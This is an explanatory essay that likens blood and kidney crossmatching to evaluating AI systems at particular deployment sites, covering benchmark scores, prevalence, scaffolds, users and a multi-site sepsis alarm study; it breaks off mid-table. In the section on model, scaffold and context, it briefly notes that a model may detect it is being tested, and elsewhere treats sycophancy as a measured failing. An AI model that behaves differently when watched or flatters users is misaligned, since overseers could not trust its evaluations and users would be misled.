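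The six cases were probably a small fraction of the patients with anti-Mur. If the staff tested each sample against one unit, and 7% of units carried Mur, the crossmatch would have found one in 14 of the samples with the antibody. Six findings would imply about 86 such samples, or 1 in 470. The other 80 or so patients happened to get a unit without Mur, so they were safe that time. A screening cell with Mur would have identified most of them before their next transfusion, but they would all have become ineligible for the electronic crossmatch.

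The Suining rate was about 1 in 6,700 samples, nearly five times the Greifswald rate of 1 in 31,228 crossmatches. Much of this gap could come from the different units, since Greifswald ran almost six crossmatches per patient. Its ten positive crossmatches came from six antibody findings. If each finding was a different patient, the Greifswald rate was about 1 in 8,900 patients, and six cases in each study are too few to distinguish that from the Suining rate. The test methods also differed, with Greifswald using antiglobulin tests, and some Suining patients may have given more than one sample.

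The two sets of missed antibodies look different, though. Greifswald's screen missed anti-Wr(a), anti-K, anti-Jk(a), anti-M and two cases of anti-P1. Suining's missed the same antibody six times, which suggests a single gap that adding one antigen to the screening cells could close.

It is unclear how much harm the gap would have caused, because the hospital gave all six patients Mur-negative blood instead of the incompatible units. Leung and colleagues write that antibodies in this family have rarely caused haemolytic transfusion reactions. All the cases they know of involved IgG, and anti-Mur was among the antibodies most often responsible.

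Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Swiss rules forbid commercial screening cells that carry Wr(a), Vw or M^g^. About 0.5% of people have anti-Vw without any transfusion or pregnancy, and it is usually a harmless IgM antibody, so a cell with Vw would produce many positive screens for little benefit. But Leung and colleagues cite a fatal reaction to a single Vw-positive unit, and a report that up to 1.4% of Swiss people have Vw-positive cells. At those rates, about 1 in 14,000 transfusions would give Vw-positive blood to a patient with anti-Vw, nearly always without harm.

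If the analogy to AI holds, a list of known hazards has the same weakness as a set of screening cells. A hospital in Sichuan that checked its wards against a list written for English-language notes could miss the same fault on every ward. Once several deployments had failed in the same way, adding that fault to the list might take less work than fully testing each new deployment.

### Patients who receive incompatible units

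Some patients need blood when no compatible unit exists. Patients with autoantibodies are the usual example, because their plasma may react with almost every unit.

*Assessing Clinical Outcomes Following Transfusion of Crossmatch-Incompatible RBCs* (2025), an article from AABB, the American blood banking association, covers a study of such patients at a New York hospital. Between May 2022 and December 2024, the hospital did 13,461 physical crossmatches, and 53 patients received 144 incompatible units. Three-quarters of the patients had autoantibodies. In others, treatment with monoclonal antibodies had interfered with the test. Transfusion reactions were rare, and the researchers found no link between them and the incompatibility. AABB opens the article by warning that incompatible units may increase the risk of haemolysis, but these results don't support that warning.

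The results don't show that ignoring a positive crossmatch is safe, either. The study left out emergencies. Even if none of the 144 units had caused haemolysis, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 48. Specialists had also approved each transfusion after considering why the unit was incompatible, and the hospital had matched two-thirds of the units for common antigens as a precaution. In Heddle's study, by contrast, nobody had selected the units after seeing the crossmatch.

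In Austria, only a specialist may release an incompatible unit of blood, and the transfusion society ÖGBT recommends a further test on the patient. The staff transfuse about 20 ml, stop, and watch the patient for 20 minutes. If there is no reaction, they continue slowly. This checks the blood against the patient more directly than any test in a tube, but it can only reveal a fast reaction.

### The kidney crossmatch

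A kidney transplant involves a different set of antigens, the human leukocyte antigens (HLA), which are on most of the body's cells and vary greatly between people. Pregnancy, transfusion or an earlier transplant can lead someone to make antibodies against another person's HLA. In the classic kidney crossmatch, the technician mixes the recipient's serum with white cells from the donor and adds complement. If the serum contains enough antibody to the donor's HLA, the cells die. Schlaf, Stöhr and colleagues (2015) write that the test had been a standard procedure for about forty years.

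The best-known evidence comes from Patel and Terasaki (1969), in *Significance of the Positive Crossmatch Test in Kidney Transplantation*. They compared transplants that had gone ahead with a positive crossmatch and with a negative one:

| Crossmatch | Transplants | Immediate failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Negative | 195 | 8 | 4% |

If the antibodies explain the whole difference, cancelling four of the crossmatch-positive transplants would have prevented about three immediate failures. A laboratory with Greifswald's rates would have to withhold 500 to 2,500 reactive red cell units to prevent one haemolytic reaction.

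Patel and Terasaki did not assign patients at random. People with a positive crossmatch were more likely to have had an earlier transplant, for example, and may have been at higher risk anyway. But that seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in immediate failure, particularly since a positive result means the recipient's antibodies killed the donor's cells in the test.

Ignoring a positive result also has worse consequences in kidney transplantation. Surgeons have no stock of kidneys to replace one that fails, and the patient has been through a major operation and returns to dialysis. But refusing a good kidney also harms the patient, and six of the 30 crossmatch-positive kidneys did not fail immediately.

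Crossmatches can give false positives. *Artificially Positive Crossmatches Not Leading to the Refusal of Kidney Donations* describes a 43-year-old woman who was offered a kidney after 17 months on the waiting list. The donor's HLA type matched hers on every antigen tested, yet the crossmatch was positive. People rarely make antibodies against their own HLA, so the staff doubted the result. They ran a second crossmatch that detects only antibodies bound to HLA molecules, and it was negative. The first test had presumably picked up something else in her serum.

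### Predicting the result without mixing samples

Transplant laboratories can often predict a kidney crossmatch from records. They first expose the patient's serum to microscopic beads, each coated with a single type of HLA molecule, and measure how much antibody binds to each. They use the results to list the HLA antigens the patient should avoid. When a kidney becomes available, they compare the list with the donor's HLA type. This comparison is called a virtual crossmatch.

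In the notation from the first section, the laboratory estimates *R* from the beads and *U* from the donor's HLA type, and it predicts a positive crossmatch if the two overlap. The much cruder electronic crossmatch for blood treats *R* as containing only the expected ABO antibodies, so a patient with any other significant antibody doesn't qualify.

Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, uses the prediction to decide which kidneys to offer a patient. Ziemann (2021), in *Determination of unacceptable HLA antigen mismatches in kidney transplant recipients*, explains that in Eurotransplant's standard kidney programme, a patient receives offers only from donors who carry none of the antigens on the patient's list. Otherwise, a hospital might find a positive crossmatch after the kidney had arrived and have to send it elsewhere. The list also determines the patient's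 virtual panel reactivity, the share of potential donors who carry at least one antigen on it. A patient whose virtual panel reactivity is 90% can accept a kidney from only one donor in ten.

Predictions are very reliable when the antibodies are strong. In UCLA Health's *Report of the 36th Single Antigen, Flow and Virtual Crossmatch Exchange* (2025), 12 laboratories both predicted and tested the crossmatch between the same serum and cells. All 12 correctly predicted a negative result with the donor's T cells and a positive result with the B cells. This was an easy case because the serum contained very strong antibodies to a class of HLA found on B cells but not on resting T cells.

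An earlier round was much harder. UCLA Health compared predictions from 16 laboratories with their later physical tests. Of the seven laboratories that got a positive result with T cells, one had predicted it, four had predicted a negative, and two had called the case borderline. The physical test was not a firm standard either, since another seven laboratories found the same pair negative. The laboratories agreed much more on B cells, where 13 of the 16 both predicted and found a positive result.

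Positive crossmatches also occur in patients with no antigens on their list. Eurotransplant (2024) counted 68 positive crossmatches, 39 of them in patients with a virtual panel reactivity of 0%. These counts cover only positive tests, so they don't give an error rate for the virtual crossmatch. Some of the positives may also have been harmless. The explanations for positive results in intended recipients included autoimmune disease, monoclonal antibody treatment and antibodies to something other than HLA.

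Another explanation was a positive serum sample from the day of the transplant, which suggests that the patient's antibodies had changed since the last screen. The virtual crossmatch can't detect changes after that screen. The national transplant network's guidance for American transplant laboratories (OPTN, 2025) therefore covers how to obtain each patient's history of exposure to foreign HLA and how often to collect new samples.

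European standards now let hospitals skip the physical crossmatch before transplantation even for some patients with HLA antibodies. According to Eurotransplant's summary, this applies only to carefully selected patients who were screened within three months of the offer, including with a single-antigen bead test.

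## Why can an AI system with good benchmark scores fail in one deployment?

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of inputs, usually run with one set of tools and prompts and without real users. If a deployment differs in any of these, the score may not predict well how the system will perform there. Even a system that performs as it did on the benchmark can be a bad choice for a site where the condition it detects is rarer, or where mistakes do more harm.

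### Different inputs

If "MS" nearly always means multiple sclerosis in the benchmark's notes, a system that always reads it that way loses almost no marks. On the invented cardiology ward from the first section, the same system misreads it for every patient who has mitral stenosis.

A different mix of easy and hard cases can also change which system does better. Suppose one system gets 96% of routine notes and 70% of complicated ones right, and another gets 94% and 80%. The first scores higher on a benchmark where nine notes in ten are routine (93.4% to 92.6%), but lower on a ward where half the notes are complicated (83% to 87%).

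Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out when a ranking can flip like this. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let *W* be the average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along the scale to match the mix at the site, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the performance gap between the two systems changes with difficulty. Then

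|gap on the benchmark − gap at the site| ≤ *L* × *W*

A system that leads on the benchmark by more than *L* × *W* must also lead at the site. Sun and colleagues found *W* to be at least 0.1 for 10 of 25 popular benchmarks, but they measured it against an even spread of difficulty, not against the work at any real site. The bound also assumes that one difficulty scale fits all systems. A note containing "MS" may be easy for one system and hard for another, so the bound cannot be relied on in the cardiology ward.

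### Different prevalence

Consider an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent, is 94%. The positive predictive value (PPV) also depends on the prevalence, which is how common sepsis is among the patients:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

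Here is the same alarm at two hospitals:

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 70 |
| Correct alarms | 12 | 42 |
| False alarms | 59 | 56 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 43% |

A nurse who answers an alarm will find sepsis about one time in six at the first hospital and more than two times in five at the second. The alarm's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, and so is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.

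Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a radiology AI system that detects unsuspected blood clots in the lung. Regulators in the US and Europe have cleared the system, which has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If half the patients have a clot, about 5% of its alarms are false. If only 3% of patients have one, 63% of its alarms are false. Klontzas and colleagues note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use groups in which about half the patients have the disease, because this keeps the sample size manageable.

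A hospital can predict this problem without running the system if it knows its own prevalence. Developers can also correct part of it. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes models that predict antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready. Adjusting the predictions to the rate of resistance at a new site brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. The AUROC did not change, because the adjustment keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk. The test was somewhat easier than real use because it used the site's actual rate during the study period, which a hospital would not know in advance.

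The arithmetic also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every site, which may not be true. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used sepsis alarm at four health systems. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases at each one, its specificity ranged from 83% to 96%.

### Different tools and prompts

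A deployed language model runs inside other software, called a scaffold or harness, that writes its prompts, gives it tools and controls when it stops. Two sites with the same model often have different scaffolds.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases at a simulated bank and scored whether they followed conduct rules. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, the best result of the four. When it had to look up the bank's rules with a search tool instead of having them in its prompt, it fell to 82.1% and last place. Another model varied by only 1.9 percentage points across all five scaffolds.

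The system can fail partly because the search tool sometimes returns the wrong pages. Across the four models, the violation rate was 17.1% when the search found no relevant rule and 10.3% when it did. Other failures occurred with every scaffold. The models often miscounted the 14 days that customers have to withdraw from a loan, and adding a reviewer didn't help, presumably because it was the same model and miscounted in the same way.

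The result is suggestive but not conclusive. If scaffolds affected all four models equally, differences as large as those Huyut found would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with six models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to the model in separate calls, and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, apparently because most of the calls left out the multiple-choice options.

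Some changes were much larger than the average. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Overall, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, so a buyer who saw just that figure might not realize how much scaffolds matter for either of these models.

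Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate on coding tasks by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly different from zero. But the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which could determine whether a deployment is affordable.

The scaffold's effect on scores may be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on one coding benchmark, depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. However, scores in the seventies leave less room to differ. On a harder coding benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

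### Different users

Most medical benchmarks give the model a written case that already contains the relevant facts, but a patient has to work out which facts are relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap.

In a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people in the UK assessed medical scenarios using either a language model or whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without an assigned model as for those with one.

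Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16 of them. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, so many participants must have seen a correct suggestion and not used it.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using it scored below 20%. Patients simulated by another language model did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's results.

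The participants were not ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now several generations old. Newer models may be better at getting missing details from users, but it is less clear that they would fix the other half of the problem, which is that people don't follow the good advice they receive.

Users also differ in what they pass on from other people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this changed the advice, mostly towards less urgent care.

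### Different costs of error

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis, *M* the cost of missing a case and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *pM* on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The alarm should therefore sound when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting on a prediction is about 9%. If the two are equally harmful, it is 50%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a good decision depends on identifying which patients are above the threshold, so errors in the predicted probabilities matter most near it. A system can score well on a benchmark that averages over every threshold because it is accurate at thresholds a particular hospital doesn't use.

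A false positive can be a worse error than a missed case. Klontzas and colleagues give the example of brain tumours, where a false positive can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or operation. They also warn that users can't always change the threshold in a commercial product. A hospital may then have to accept the vendor's choice.

The relative harm of missed cases and false alarms can also determine which of two systems is better. Suppose a rival to the sepsis alarm described above has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%. At the hospital with 7% prevalence, the rival misses 14 fewer cases per 1,000 patients but raises 93 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed case does more harm than about 6.6 false alarms. At the hospital with 2% prevalence, it misses only four fewer cases per 1,000 patients and raises 98 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed case does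 more harm than 24.5 false alarms.

### Same model, different behaviour

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put several of these mechanisms into one formula:

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

*B* is the deployed system's behaviour, *M* the model, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context, which includes the users, the task and human oversight. Context could also include whether the model detects that someone is testing it.

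In one thought experiment, two clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A patient who asks about a drug interaction will get different treatment at the two clinics. Since the model is identical, no test of the model alone could reveal the difference. Statisticians call the deployed system's behavior non-identifiable from such tests, because the same test results are compatible with more than one behavior.

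The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how large the differences are. A donor's blood group doesn't determine whether a unit will suit a patient either, but when the groups match and the antibody screen is clean, the risk is only about one haemolytic reaction per million transfusions. Two of Gringras's scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Only measurement can show whether a model-level score is good enough for a given purpose.

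Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. The first is an audit of 16 benchmarks, in which two outside coders scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight aspects of how people work with AI systems. All 16 scored 0 on verification support, because none measured whether an answer helps the user check it. Fifteen also scored 0 on whether users can steer how the model does its work. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the system's mistakes can therefore learn little from its performance on these benchmarks.

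The second is an experiment with 180 transcripts. Three models answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. One of the prompts asked for verification support, such as stated assumptions and ways to check the answer. Two coders, who did not know which prompt had produced which answer, scored the results from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 questions that left out information the model needed:

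| Model | Plain prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum but did not improve GPT-4o's. Vishwarupe and colleagues call GPT-4o "saturated", which is an odd term because it scored only 0.33 out of 2. Llama scored lower with the prompt than without it, although the differences between its scores on the four prompts could be due to chance.

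A deployer who tested the prompt on Claude and then switched to GPT-4o would lose nearly all the benefit. But the experiment is small, and it partly measures how well each model follows an instruction. It also varied only the scaffold, so it is not direct evidence about different users or workplaces.

### Same score, different decisions

Different systems can also have the same score. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described how models from the same training process, with nearly equal test scores, could behave very differently on unfamiliar data. The models might differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training. They called this underspecification because the training data and test score don't specify which of many possible models the developer will get.

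Later work treats underspecification as something to measure. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to show that one medical imaging model is better than another. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines what happens when a prostate cancer risk model's predictions violate relationships that clinicians expect, and adds to calls for stress tests beyond the usual test set.

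Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn the problem into a test of the benchmark itself. A benchmark is complete for a decision if all systems with the same result call for the same decision. Here are four invented systems for the cardiology ward:

| System | Benchmark score | Reads the ward's "MS" correctly? | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | Yes | Use |
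| 2 | 92 | No | Reject |
| 3 | 74 | Yes | Reject, too many other errors |
| 4 | 74 | No | Reject |

A score of 74 is enough to reject a system, but a score of 92 is not enough to decide whether to use one, because one system with that score is safe to use and another is not. The benchmark is therefore enough to decide on only two of the four systems. Running each system on a few ward notes that contain "MS" would be enough to decide on all four.

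In Mansouri and Arai's notation, *E* is the evidence from the benchmark and *D* is the right decision. The benchmark is complete when *D* = *φ*(*E*) for some rule *φ*, meaning that the evidence is enough to work out the decision. Fixing an incomplete benchmark therefore requires new information about the systems or the site. Further analysis of the same evidence can't fix it. For example, converting the scores to ranks or percentiles would leave systems 1 and 2 tied.

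*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It argues that some assumptions linking a benchmark to a deployment, such as the assumption that a proxy outcome can stand in for the real one, can't be settled by any benchmark.

Mansouri and Arai demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which success in deployment depends partly on a property of each candidate that the benchmark doesn't measure. They used a standard method to calculate ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges did so 94.98% of the time for the measured property but only 10.07% of the time for the deployment property. When they recalibrated the method with data on the deployment property, the rate for that property rose to 94.42%.

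The simulation shows that a well-calibrated margin of error on a benchmark may be useless as a margin of error for a deployment. The 10.07% does not estimate how often benchmarks mislead people, because Mansouri and Arai chose how much of the deployment property the benchmark would miss, and coverage was better when it missed less.

Their real data, mostly from toxicology and materials science, suggest that strict completeness is too demanding. In one toxicology dataset, they grouped compounds that had identical results on seven laboratory tests. They report that in 97.9% of these groups, some compounds were positive on a further test and others were negative. Yet assuming the majority result for each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of compounds.

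Type and screen would fail the strict standard too. The Norwegian woman who died from an antibody to Wr(a) had the same results before transfusion as many patients who came to no harm. Mansouri and Arai therefore also give a version that weighs costs. Extra testing is worthwhile when

cost of one extra test < cost of one wrong decision × (wrong decisions avoided / extra tests done)

In the toxicology data, an extra test was worthwhile if it cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision. In a materials dataset, where the original evidence was much less informative, the limit was 20.7%. A red cell crossmatch after a negative screen prevents about one haemolytic reaction per million tests, so by the same formula its limit is about a millionth of the cost of a reaction.

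### System, site and interaction effects

Suppose several systems each run at several sites. Leaving random error aside, every result is a sum of four parts:

result = average + system effect + site effect + interaction

The system effect is how much better or worse a system does than the others, averaged over all sites. The site effect is how much easier or harder a site is for all systems. The interaction is whatever remains, and is specific to one pairing of system and site.

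Blood transfusion has rough equivalents of all three, though this mapping is only a proposal. Group O red cells suit patients of any ABO group, which is like a system effect. A patient whose autoantibodies react with almost every unit is like a difficult site. The Chennai patient with anti-Fy(a) could receive some units but not others, which is an interaction.

The two sepsis alarms show how the sum works. Count each false alarm as one unit of cost and each missed case as ten:

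| Cost per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alarm | 139 | 336 |
| Sensitive alarm | 197 | 289 |

The four results average 240. The strict alarm's average cost across the two hospitals is about 3 below that overall average, and the 2% hospital's average cost across the two alarms is about 72 below it. Those effects alone would give the strict alarm a cost of 165 at the 2% hospital. The actual cost is 139, so the interaction is −26.

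When a hospital compares two systems, the site effect cancels because it is the same for both. Only the interaction between system and site can make one system best at one site and another best elsewhere. Here the system effect is tiny, and the interaction is large enough that the strict alarm is better at the first hospital and the sensitive alarm at the second.

A site effect can still determine whether any system is worth using. At a hospital where 0.5% of patients have sepsis, the loss per 1,000 patients is 50 with no alarm, 80 with the strict alarm and 169 with the sensitive one. The strict alarm is the better of the two, but the hospital would do better with neither.

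The interaction follows from the prevalence, the costs and each alarm's known error rates, so nobody had to test the alarms at these hospitals to find it. A virtual crossmatch similarly predicts the result from records. A deployment-specific test is more useful for interactions that nobody can calculate in advance, such as one caused by a local abbreviation.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the size of interactions between models and scaffolds across a set of agent benchmarks, in which models use tools to complete tasks. They calculated how well the ranking of models in one scaffold agrees with the ranking in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for a scientific programming benchmark, at 0.852, and lowest for a benchmark on using websites, at 0.151. Most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates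 are imprecise. The plausible range for the lowest one is 0.004 to 0.577.

Adding more questions to a benchmark doesn't remove this problem. Write *V* for variance, a measure of how much results differ. With an unlimited number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues' formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models becomes

reliability = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(model–scaffold interaction) / number of scaffolds)

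Even unlimited tasks would raise the website benchmark's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues did not test whether deployment sites behave like scaffolds, but if they do, a hospital would learn little about its own wards from a longer version of the same benchmark.

Other work suggests smaller interactions between models and scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the models' ranking stable. We would expect this if a scaffold helps or hurts all models by similar amounts.

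Even when two systems keep the same order on average, that order can reverse on particular tasks. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the scaffold Codex had a success rate 1.5 percentage points higher than a rival, OpenClaw. Codex did better on 24 of the 48 tasks and worse on 19, so a site whose work consisted mainly of those 19 would have been better off with OpenClaw. Some of the reversals were probably luck, though, because each model had only three runs on each task.

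## How well do general scores predict performance at a particular site?

A model's score on one general test closely predicts its scores on others, and general scores often predict fairly well which of two systems will do better at a new site. They are less useful for predicting how well a system will perform at a particular site or for choosing that site's alarm threshold. In the one large experiment with members of the public, chatbots' exam scores barely predicted how well people did when using them.

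### Predicting one benchmark from others

The best evidence for general scores comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Then they hid some of these scores and tried to recover them from the rest.

Their method gives each model two numbers, *x* and *y*, and each benchmark two weights, *p* and *q*. If *s* is the model's score as a fraction, the prediction is roughly

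ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ≈ *px* + *qy*

The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a predicted score can't fall outside those limits. The software holds the benchmarks' weights fixed while it fits the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats.

A hypothetical model has *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. On a benchmark with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the right side is 1.8, which corresponds to a score of 86%. On a benchmark with weights 0.2 and 0.9, it is 1.3, or 79%.

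Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden score. That is close to the noise in the data, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a different harness can move a score on the same benchmark by more than five points. With a five-point margin on the true scores, the predictions ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict the rest with a median error of 3.93 points.

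The method also worked on new models. For each of 27 releases, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores using only data from before the release and five of the model's own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. They also cite an earlier study of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance. Someone choosing a model for general work probably doesn't need to run dozens of benchmarks.

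A hospital ward is different because nobody knows its *p* and *q*. The method can estimate a benchmark's weights only from other models' scores on that benchmark, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped any benchmark with fewer than eight scores. A hospital would have to run several systems on its own notes before the method could predict how another would do there. Those runs would already be deployment-specific tests, although the method might save the hospital some work on the next one.

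Even with good weights, the two numbers capture only strengths and weaknesses that tend to occur together across many models. If one model reads "MS" as multiple sclerosis on a cardiology ward and equally capable models don't, the prediction will miss the fault. A median error also doesn't show how far off the worst predictions are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept much of this and write that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails and how it performs on new kinds of data.

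In the proposed transfusion analogy, this is like predicting one of a donor's antigens from the others. It could reduce the amount of blood typing needed, but it would provide no information about the recipient's antibodies.

### Familiar data and new data

Image recognition researchers have tested more directly whether scores carry over to new data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two standard benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on ImageNet, the larger benchmark, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

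Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) when the data changed more, for example when wildlife photographs came from cameras in new places. On a graph of each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points usually lie close to a line. A buyer could then trust the ranking of the models, but would still need some results from the new setting to know where the line is.

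One of the exceptions was Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. Its standard test uses a hospital that supplied none of the training images, and accuracy at the familiar hospitals was a much weaker guide to accuracy at the new one. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets, including this one, where models that did better on familiar data could do worse on new data. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause such a reversal.

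Most of this work compares image classifiers. The question is harder even to pose for language models, because developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure which inputs resemble it.

### One sepsis alarm at four health systems

Epic, a US company that sells hospital record software, supplies the sepsis alarm that Wong and colleagues tested. The alarm gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits and tested version 2 of the alarm, which customers can tune on their own past patients. All four health systems had done so before they switched it on.

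| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis prevalence in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. That range predicted the group's overall performance reasonably well and was, if anything, slightly low. It was less useful for predicting performance at a single hospital, because only Oregon's result fell inside it.

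The threshold varied far more. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Some of this variation may come from the tuning, which gave each site a slightly different model, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at every site. Wong and colleagues had no untuned version for comparison.

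AUROC also poorly predicted how often an alarm would be right. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon or Emory, mainly because sepsis was rarer there. But alarms were less frequent at sites with higher AUROC. At these settings, the published rates imply alarms on about 190 of every 1,000 visits at Michigan, 150 at Oregon, 80 at Emory and 50 at MetroHealth.

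The last row of the table shows a problem that no general score would reveal. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if the hospital has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then had no usable score, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. If those patients count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, not 60%. The number of patients without a usable score depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood.

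The ranking of the two versions carried over much better. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four sites, at every threshold and on every measure in the study. That is good evidence that most of the more than 100 organisations still using version 1 in August 2025 would gain by switching, even without a test of their own. The comparison somewhat favours version 2, though, because the sites had tuned it on their own patients.

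Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and at its best site it scored higher than version 2 did at Michigan. A buyer who compared reports on the two versions from different hospitals could therefore have picked the worse model. Comparing reports from the same hospital would have avoided this site effect.

A hospital may be able to predict its own result partly from what it knows about its patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the alarm works better for patients who arrive with sepsis than for those who develop it on a ward. At Emory and MetroHealth, where AUROC was highest, 71.5% and 60.3% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan and 44.2% at Oregon. But Michigan and Oregon also contributed only large specialist hospitals with more complicated patients, and four sites are too few to separate these explanations.

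The scoring method affects the AUROC about as much as the hospital does. Michigan's AUROC is 0.82 when each visit counts once. When every 15-minute score counts separately, it drops to 0.75 for sepsis within the next four hours and 0.72 for sepsis at any time during the stay. These choices alone could account for a difference of 0.10 between a vendor's figure and a hospital's own.

### Vendor figures and outside tests

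Epic sells several other prediction tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of them, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis results here are all for version 1.

| Tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests | Range of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
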